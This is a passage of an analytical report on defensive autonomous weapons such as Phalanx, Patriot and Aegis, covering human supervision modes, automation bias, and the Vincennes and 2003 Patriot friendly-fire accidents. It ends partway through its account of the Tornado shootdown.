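# Defensive Autonomous Weapons: Accident and Escalation Risk as Deployment Grows

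## What defensive autonomous weapons are and how people supervise them

A defensive autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it to the right mode, selects and engages incoming threats to a ship, base, vehicle or area without a separate human decision for each shot. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles in the last seconds of their flight, entered service in 1980. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) traces the idea to the Mark 56, an air defence system that Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab invented during the Second World War.

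If there were ten times as many defensive autonomous weapons, we might simply see more of what has happened since 1980, or accidents and crises might unfold differently. Which is more likely depends on what the weapon does during an engagement and what the person supervising it can still do in the time available.

None of this requires artificial intelligence in the current sense. The US Department of Defense counts as autonomous any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* and point out that it covers missile interceptors and landmines.

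### One engagement, step by step

Take a ship with an anti-ship missile coming towards it. The sequence runs roughly like this, and other defensive systems follow it with different sensors and weapons:

1. Detect. A search radar sends out radio signals and picks up a reflection.
2. Track. A computer joins successive reflections into a path with a speed and a direction.
3. Classify. The computer tests whether the path belongs to a threat. Phalanx applies three tests, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen: whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls inside a set range, which the crew can adjust.
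4. Rank. If several threats arrive together, the computer puts them in order. Close-in guns generally take the most imminent one first. Israel's Iron Dome, which protects towns and bases from rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and may recommend letting it fall if nothing of value is there.
5. Assign a weapon. The system pairs the threat with a launcher or gun and computes a point of interception.
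6. Fire.
7. Assess. The sensors check whether the threat is still flying, and the system or the crew fires again if it is.

The third step relies on speed and path, which describe how an object moves and are only indirect evidence of what it is. Missile defence systems often add identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query and reply by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. Operators also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark out zones where firing is safe. But IFF can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that fails to answer may be hostile or civilian, or its transponder may be broken. Most close-in guns lack IFF.

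In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) distinguish three kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, also called supervised autonomy, the system engages by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person can observe the system and stop it in time.

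| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Machine proposes, person checks | Machine, person can object | Machine |
| Rank, assign a weapon | Machine proposes, person can change the order | Machine, person watches | Machine |
| Fire | Person approves each engagement | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
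| Assess | Person decides whether to fire again | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |

Even an operator who approves every shot relies on a radar track that a computer has built, labelled and ranked. The operator can make mistakes or show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Which column a system belongs in depends more on time than on hardware. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), a podcast interview, Scharre gives the example of a thermostat, whose owner supervises it while at home and is out of the loop after leaving, though the device has not changed. For a weapon, the column depends on whether the operator has time to notice a problem, understand it and act.

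This is also why writers use the labels differently. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) uses a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It classes a machine that picks the target and then waits for approval as "on the loop", where Scharre and Horowitz would call it in the loop. The paper argues that when an air defence system runs at machine speed, a required approval can become a veto that the operator has only a few seconds to use. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had gone further in 2013, writing that a supervisor is in effect out of the loop if the machine's decisions are too fast and too opaque to follow.

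Scharre and Horowitz are more comfortable with these weapons, but they concede that a supervisor may not manage to stop the first wrong engagement. The supervisor can stop later ones, if necessary by physically disabling the system, because the crew sits next to it. On their account, a human on the loop limits how long a malfunction lasts but does not prevent it.

### Why the automatic mode exists

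The reason for giving up the approval step is time, and for a ship one can work out roughly how much there is. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a missile that skims the sea until it is close. Allowing for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere, a radar at height h₁ first sees an object at height h₂ at a distance of about

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

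with d in kilometres and the heights in metres. For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, that gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers this in about 92 seconds. At 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes about 32.

All seven steps have to fit into that time. The radar needs time to build a track, and the interceptor has to reach the missile while it is still some distance away. Bode and Watts report that many close-in systems take around six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. In six seconds the faster missile travels about 5 km. They also put the working range of close-in systems at around 15 km, which the faster missile crosses in under 18 seconds.

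Suppose, for illustration, that a trained operator needs ten seconds to look at a track and approve a shot. With one missile approaching at 300 m/s, the operator can do this with more than a minute to spare. If four missiles arrive together at 850 m/s, approving the shots one at a time takes 40 seconds, but the ship has only 32.

Scharre and Horowitz give the usual justification for these modes, which is that militaries have used them where it would be "physically impossible" for people to approve each engagement and still defend effectively. On the numbers above, that is true of fast missiles in salvos but not of a single subsonic missile. A ship that receives tracks from an aircraft or a distant radar also has more warning than the sensors on its own mast can give it. The automatic mode is therefore justified mainly in or near a saturation attack, one with more simultaneous threats than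 the defence can handle. Scharre's explanation in the Future of Life Institute interview is closer to this. He says that so many missiles may come in so fast that the crew has to activate a mode that shoots at all of them under preset rules.

Navies began to take low-flying anti-ship missiles seriously after 1967, when Egyptian attack boats used them to sink the Israeli destroyer Eilat. The development work that followed led to Phalanx.

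### The main families

Phalanx is a close-in weapon, a type used for point defence, which means protecting one ship, vehicle or site. In automatic mode it carries out the whole sequence, including firing. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that with all air defence systems a commander decides whether to activate the system, oversees it and can stop it at any time. They assume that close-in guns normally run with a human on the loop because these guns are the last line of defence, but they say there is too little public information about the rules of engagement for a detailed comparison. Practice may well differ between navies. Bode and Watts quote a British minister who stated in a 2014 answer that Phalanx can acquire its own targets but a person must authorise weapon release.

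Area defence protects a wide region and uses longer-range missiles. Patriot, a US land-based system used in about a dozen countries, combines a radar, a command post and launchers, and can engage both aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew can run it in manual or automatic mode, depending on the type of threat and how imminent it is. They have less choice against ballistic missiles. John Hawley, who has studied Patriot crews for the US Army, considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part directly in each one. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, links a ship's radars to its weapons and handles both attack and defence. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its full automatic mode is for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

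Vehicle active protection systems work over much shorter times and distances. Trophy, an Israeli system that the Israeli army used on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014, detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and fires at it just before impact. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 models of this kind. All are designed to run the entire sequence without a person, because there is too little time for anyone to authorise or even supervise an engagement. According to a US congressional report they cite, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 m away, while one that takes half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from 10 m. The crew can override Trophy or shut it down, so a human is on the loop between engagements but not during one. On an unmanned vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts itself down if the link to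 the remote operator fails.

Sentry guns are the odd family, because they aim at people. Super aEgis II, a South Korean turret with a 12.7 mm gun, can reportedly detect and lock on to a human-sized target at up to 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. It works mainly from heat and motion and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The manufacturer, DODAAM, first designed it to do everything by itself, including warning the intruder through a loudspeaker. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, and DODAAM then offered three modes:

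- in the loop, where the operator enters a password to unlock the gun and gives the command to shoot
- on the loop, where the operator watches and can override it
- out of the loop, with no supervision in real time

According to DODAAM, every user at the time of Boulanin and Verbruggen's study had set it to the first, leaving its built-in autonomy unused. These users guard air bases and other fixed sites against people on foot, so they face much less time pressure than a ship's crew.

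Scharre and Horowitz describe a fairly narrow pattern of use up to 2015, with sentry guns as an exception. The other weapons defended occupied bases and vehicles against missiles, rockets or aircraft, and their supervisors could watch them in real time and reach the off switch. Much of the operating experience with such weapons comes from these conditions.

### How many countries have them

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that operated or were developing a defensive system with a supervised automatic mode. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) listed at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, 63 of which had more than one type. It also listed 10 countries with vehicle protection systems and four with sentry guns, though two of those four entries (Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) were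 based only on reports.

The jump from 30 to 89 countries almost certainly reflects different counting rules. Scharre and Horowitz worked from a selection of examples, while SIPRI's map covers "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems and goes back to the Soviet S-75 missile of 1957. Later writers have mostly repeated these numbers. Scharre still said "at least 30" in 2020, and Bode and Watts repeated 89 in 2021, though their own catalogue of 28 air defence systems covers at least 60 user states. All of these figures are now out of date. They also count countries, which is a poor guide to exposure. Calculating an accident rate would require the number of weapons and the hours they spend in automatic mode. Partial weapon counts exist, such as the more than 850 Phalanx guns that Bode and Watts report for 2017, but the hours are much harder to find.

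### "Defensive" describes a use

Whether a missile battery is defensive depends on how it is used rather than how it is built. A Patriot that protects an airfield from ballistic missiles can also hit a crewed aircraft, and whether that counts as defence depends on where the aircraft was and what it was doing. The Russian S-400 reportedly reaches targets 250 km away, so a battery near a border can close a good part of a neighbour's airspace without moving. Among short-range systems, Phalanx can engage small boats, and Rosoboronexport, Russia's state-owned arms exporter, advertises the AK-630M-2, a similar ship gun, for use against people and firing positions on shore.

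For this reason, Lundgren and Wood argue that a basic definition of autonomous weapons should be neutral about use, and that the defensive role should be added where it matters. In 2026, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed a definition that covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood point out that this wording could inadvertently cover a system designed to engage only objects, if debris from a target it hit fell on an inhabited area.

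These weapons can kill people their owners never meant to attack, so their failures can have political as well as military consequences. Accidental escalation occurs when a conflict grows because of an event nobody in authority intended, such as a battery firing on a neighbour's aircraft by mistake. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows because a deliberate act had an effect its author did not foresee. For example, one side might switch its batteries to automatic as a precaution, and the other might take this for preparation to attack. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. A defence can undermine it if it would greatly weaken the victim's retaliation against the side that struck first.

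## How a supervised system comes to fire at the wrong target

An unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, usually takes several failures in a row. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer labelled a friendly British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed to correct the label. The battery needed human approval to fire, but the crew gave it, and the battery shot down the jet.

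### The chain, link by link

When an identification friend or foe (IFF) system works badly, the crew loses the one signal that could clear a friendly aircraft. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's IFF had performed very poorly in 2003. Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

The system then classifies the track, and a rule written for missiles will accept anything that moves like one. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls such rules brittle because they cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. An engineer at the prime contractor told him that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of other traffic. Sometimes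 the track does not correspond to any object. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, writes that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, they could produce "ghost" tracks of ballistic missiles.

A display can hide uncertainty about a target from its operators. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis displays showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. An engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing this. Labels can also hide uncertainty, since a track that barely met the criteria for a missile may look the same on screen as one that easily met them.

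The operator often has very little time to decide. A British inquiry found that the crew in the Tornado case had about one minute. Controls can also do more than the operator intends. In the other Patriot shootdown of 2003, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode.

Nobody can recall a burst from a gun, but a Patriot operator can abort an interceptor missile in flight, according to Hawley. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in that second case for not doing so, which Hawley considers hindsight. Aborting only helps if someone notices the mistake in time, and an interceptor flying at 1,000 m/s reaches an aircraft 20 km away in 20 seconds.

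If these safeguards worked independently, the whole chain would rarely fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000, IFF misses a tenth of those errors, and the crew approves a tenth of the wrong labels that remain. The chance of a wrong shot is then

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000

for each aircraft. If the crew takes labels on trust and approves nine tenths of them, the chance rises to 9 in 100,000. Scharre describes the three safeguards that failed in the Tornado case as separate and independent. That seems too generous to the third one, because the crew was judging the label with the computer's own output in front of it.

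### Why supervision is weaker than it sounds

Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Early studies he worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service the Army told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley says the Army came out of the war overconfident and relied more on the automatic mode, while using less experienced crews and training them less. He had warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army asked his laboratory to find out what had gone wrong.

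Major General Michael Vane described a Patriot watch as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, people are very bad at staying alert through long periods in which nothing unusual happens, and no one should design a system that depends on it. An operator who has been running the engagement by hand already knows which tracks are which when the alarm comes, but a supervisor still has to work that out, along with what the computer is about to do and why. Supervisors notice problems later and take longer to act.

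Operators' skills also fade, because the computer does the work that used to keep them fresh. Simulators help, but they can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in. Before 2003 the Army trained Patriot crews largely through rote drills, which in Hawley's view made the crews as brittle as the software. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The crew nominally supervises the weapon but cannot judge when to stop it.

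*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate machine can still be safer overall. Suppose a computer mislabels 10 tracks in 1,000 and the crew catches half of the errors, so 5 get through. An improved version mislabels 1 in 1,000, but the crew trusts it more and catches only a tenth of its errors, so 0.9 get through on average. The improved system lets through less than a fifth as many errors, but almost all of that safety comes from the computer, so it would be a mistake to count the crew as a second full safeguard.

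After 2003, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents also kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script. His essay is the testimony of someone whose warnings the Army had ignored, and it contains no measured rates of inattention or error. The test incidents are probably his best evidence, since they show that the problem continued after the crews and software of 2003 had been replaced.

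### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most real rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experiment randomized whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as having "undergone extensive testing" or as still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

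Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence among people who know a little. About half of the advice was right, so many of these switches were sensible. These figures measure how willing people are to follow a machine, which is only part of automation bias.

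Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to determine the answer. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested AI as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched about as often for either.

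This is some evidence that military education reduces automation bias, or at least that people who choose a military career are less prone to it. It doesn't show that Patriot crews would do as well, because the experiment was easier in several ways:

- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. On a radar screen the computer's label is usually there from the start.
- The advice was wrong about half the time. An operator whose system is nearly always right has much more reason to stop checking.
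- The survey took the cadets about 12 minutes, so it could not measure what happens at the end of a long, quiet watch.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The numbers may not support this conclusion, because the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. The paper says the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which gives roughly 519 trials with advice of any kind, and the paper's percentages are based on 516. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The same problem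 would make the 8.3% and 18.2% too low, since some participants had already given the wrong answer and could not switch to it.

### How much damage before someone stops it

Whether a system fails and how bad the failure gets are separate matters. Scharre calls the second one damage potential: the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it or it runs out of ammunition. It depends on:

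- the inherent hazard, meaning how destructive the weapon is and what is around it
- the time from the start of the failure to its correction
- the rate of fire
- the size of the magazine
- the weapon's reach

Scharre describes these factors in words. One simple estimate of the number of wrong engagements is the smallest of T/t, M and R, where T is the time until someone stops the system, t is the interval between engagements, M is the number of engagements the magazine allows, and R is the number of wrong targets within reach. Multiplying this estimate by the harm of one engagement gives the damage potential.

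Take a system that engages a target every 5 seconds, with a crew that needs 20 seconds to notice a failure, understand it and stop the firing. It makes about 20/5 = 4 wrong engagements. A system that waits for approval makes at most one before a person can review the result, provided the crew does review it before approving the next shot. With a magazine of eight interceptors and plenty of wrong targets in reach, the supervised system's numbers look like this:

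| Time until the crew stops it | Wrong engagements, one system | Ten identical systems failing together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 40 |
| 60 seconds | 8 (magazine empty) | 80 |

For many defensive weapons, the harm a failure can do depends mainly on how many friendly aircraft are within range. A close-in gun on a ship far out at sea may have none within range, so it can fail for a full minute and hit nothing. A long-range battery beside a busy air corridor could have dozens of friendly aircraft within range.

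The last column of the table describes a common-mode failure, in which one flaw makes many identical systems fail in the same way. Scharre argues that people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, whereas a software flaw is present in every copy. He cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, or 100 to 500 in a program of a million lines. Most of these errors never matter, but when eight US F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line.

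The F-22s all failed at once because they encountered the trigger at the same time. Ten ships in different seas probably would not encounter it together, and after the first accident the other nine crews could switch to manual. The figure of 40 is more realistic for batteries that share an airspace, or if an enemy has found the flaw and feeds false signals to all the systems at once. Requiring a person's approval lowers the figure for ten systems to at most ten, and to fewer if some crews doubt the label. That benefit depends on crews judging differently, and they may well all make the same mistake if an army trains them to trust the computer, as the US Army did with Patriot.

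### People misidentify targets too

The comparison so far has been with a careful human, but real people make many mistakes too. On the Vincennes, Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Kahn and colleagues' practice rounds had no time limit and hid no information, yet civilians identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, about the same as guessing, and cadets identified 77%. Neither group had the training of a radar crew, but an adviser that was right 90% of the time would have improved both scores even if everyone had followed it blindly.

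Automation can also prevent some errors. C-RAM, a US system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, automatically creates a "do not engage" sector around each friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre thinks the computer tracks friendly aircraft more reliably than people could, and he presents C-RAM as a model because its human and automatic safeguards overlap. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that defending against a saturation attack requires a high level of automation.

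In the damage-potential example, if each failure of the supervised system causes four wrong engagements and each failure of the approval system causes one, the supervised system does less harm overall as long as it fails less than a quarter as often. Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might be less likely to fail than a human-controlled one, but he worries about many failures at once, which an average does not capture. A neighbouring state would find ten wrong engagements in one minute much harder to accept as an accident than ten over ten years.

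### Three explanations of these accidents

Sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory offers one explanation for why the safeguards fail together. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before people can intervene. The textbook case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The main failures happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open, because their instruments gave them no way to know. Scharre and Hawley both describe the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents in this sense.

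Other researchers have studied "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute the low accident rate to a culture of constant wariness. Such organisations also let the people with the most expertise make decisions, whatever their rank, and they learn from small failures. Hawley says Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

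Ding thinks both theories start too late, after the weapon has entered service. He blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which the military fixes its requirements at the start and the contractor designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. This leads to confusing displays and undiscovered faults, and even the faults that testers find may go uncorrected.

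| | Normal accident theory | High-reliability organisations | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Complexity and tight coupling | Weak training and safety culture | Operators had too little say in the design |
| Typical trigger | A combination nobody foresaw | A mistake the crew failed to contain | A predictable fault nobody fixed |
| Where accidents should be most common | Wherever such systems are used most | In units with inexperienced crews | In systems built by the waterfall method |
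| Best remedy | Simpler systems with more slack, or not using them | Better crews and a more wary culture | Early and repeated testing with operators |

The two Patriot shootdowns support different explanations. Patriot's poor IFF was a long-known problem when it contributed to the loss of the Tornado, and operational tests had also shown that the computer could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. That history fits Ding's account much better than Perrow's normal accident theory. More experienced operators might have helped, but Ding doubts it, because they would still have had little time and poor information. The other shootdown began with a ghost track, and he concedes that Perrow's theory explains it best.

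Ding draws on government auditors' interviews about Aegis testing, which were free of hindsight because they ended in March 1988, four months before the Vincennes fired. The auditors found that crews in the tests could work out roughly when a threat would come, from which direction and of what type. Success in such tests is therefore weak evidence of how a crew will cope with an unexpected aircraft.

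Even so, Ding's argument is far from proven. All four of his cases are American, and he acknowledges that each had several overlapping causes. Investigators can find some earlier complaint from an engineer after almost any accident. Showing that the waterfall method causes accidents would require comparing accident rates between weapons developed in different ways, and Ding does not have those data. His one positive example is a flight-planning tool that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours, but this was a single operation and the tool was not a weapon.

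The three accounts also disagree about what happens as more countries buy these weapons. Perrow would expect accidents to increase with use, even where crews are good. If the high-reliability researchers are right, much depends on whether the new owners can build and keep experienced crews. On Ding's account the main concern is the design, because every country that buys a flawed system gets the same flaw.

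## Accidents from 1988 to 2014

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite this accident, although the ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly from take-off to impact and people decided to fire. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their computers displayed incoming missiles that did not exist. Official inquiries examined the Vincennes and Patriot cases closely, which makes these cases much better evidence than the smaller accidents of the period.

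### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

For *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty worked from the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the radar measured second by second and what most of the operators did at their consoles.

Iranian gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter that morning, and Vincennes was shooting at them with its guns when the Airbus took off. The flight left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared, 27 minutes late. Its normal route to Dubai passed almost directly over the ship. What followed took about seven minutes (distances are in nautical miles, each 1.85 km):

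- 47 miles: the radar detects the aircraft. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crosses the coast.
- 34 miles: the identification supervisor sees a military IFF code on his console and reports a possible F-14 fighter.
- 28 miles: the ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. He agrees, but wants a warning first. An officer jumps up and calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises his hand to show that he has heard.
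- 20 miles: the captain's air-defence adviser asks to fire. The captain holds off, because the ship has picked up no signals from a fighter's radar.
- 15 miles: an operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending.
- 10 miles: the captain has turned the firing key and two missiles leave the ship. The first one hits at 8 miles.

The tapes contradict the crew on almost every point that mattered:

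| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, which all aircraft can use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 ft at launch | Descending, and at about 7,800 ft |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside its airway, about 3 miles from the centreline | Turning off the airway into an attack position |

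The military code probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had queried the track through a separate console. He had to set by hand the distance from which this console accepted replies. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but he left the distance set to the airfield. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far over the sea, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. The code appeared only once, and the main Aegis computer never matched it to the airliner.

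The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the data to fit what he already expects. Fogarty also thought that the operator might have mixed up altitude and range, or that he read out only the range and others took it for altitude. This is quite plausible because the aircraft was at 12,370 ft when it was 12 miles away, so others could easily have heard a countdown of the range in miles ("twelve, eleven, ten") as a falling altitude in thousands of feet.

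Another explanation is a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis had replaced the airliner's first number, 4474, with 4131, which a nearby US frigate, the Sides, had entered for the same aircraft. Ding's *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, in which the old number then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who called up 4474 would then have received the wrong aircraft's data. Fogarty's timeline partly supports this. It shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds and getting an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, nearly the speed the crew reported. But that aircraft was at 11,900 ft, and its number disappeared from the system about 40 seconds later, before most of the reports of a descent. The mix-up may explain the reported speed better than the reported dive.

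The crew could have caught the error. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, noted in his endorsement of the investigation that the air-defence adviser had a console directly in front of him, and a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser said he had worked with the operators before and had no reason to doubt them. The captain was mostly watching the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the crew was turning the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. He decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft.

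Some operators aboard the Sides, about 18 miles away, concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. Their captain judged it no threat to his ship, partly because it would not pass close by and had no radar switched on.

#### Would better information have stopped the captain?

Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. In his endorsement he pointed out that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and that nobody had ever claimed it could. An attacker might disguise itself by transmitting a civilian code, and Iranian military aircraft had sometimes followed airline routes. An aircraft in the Airbus's position could have attacked even while climbing. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the captain's decision, so Crowe thought it unlikely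 that the report had determined that decision, though Crist thought it might have been pivotal.

Crowe is right that correct data would not have proved the aircraft harmless. But the crew misidentified the aircraft to the captain and wrongly told him that it was diving and had turned towards his ships, and it's hard to believe that correcting all three errors would have made no difference. Their recent experience also made the crew more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. In the month before the accident, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. At least 125 of these challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners.

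The airliner's crew never answered the warnings from Vincennes. The ship sent some on a military frequency and others on the international distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb. The warnings were also ambiguous, because an airline pilot who heard a call to an "Iranian fighter" or "unknown aircraft" might not have realised it was meant for him.

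The Navy removed the section on the ship's Aegis settings before it released the investigation, but the timeline shows people acting at each step of the launch. The missile supervisor asked for confirmation of the order and pressed the button that authorised firing, and the captain turned the key. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken. The other was in automatic mode but could not shoot because a "hold fire" was on.

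#### The official finding and the changes

Fogarty found no negligence and concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had. He called Aegis's performance excellent and partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist issued the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

The recommendations suggest that the equipment contributed more to the accident than the word "excellent" implies. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large shared screens and to find a way for the IFF console to follow the selected aircraft. Crowe added that the screens should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which an engineer at RCA had argued for in the 1970s. Fogarty also wanted exercises in which some targets flew like airliners, clearer radio warnings, and new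 civilian routes that kept aircraft above 25,000 ft over the Gulf. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe announced that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 ft, outside its normal air corridor. The ship's recordings were accurate, but the crew had reported the wrong facts, and nobody ashore could check them until analysts had read the tapes.

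### Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot's automatic mode was badly suited to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted up to 40 US Patriot batteries and 22 from four allied countries. Over 30 days they faced nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same theatre. The batteries had no general air-defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles.

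The batteries engaged all nine missiles. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board called this a substantial success, though it acknowledged that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had in 1991. The same batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents within about two weeks.

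#### The Tornado, 23 March

A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system's computer misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew accepted the identification and fired, killing both airmen.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry traced the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile to rules that covered many kinds of these missiles from around the world. The board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado matched the rules' criteria as it descended towards its base. It also failed to answer the battery's IFF query, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the crew. An older IFF mode might have identified the aircraft as friendly, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

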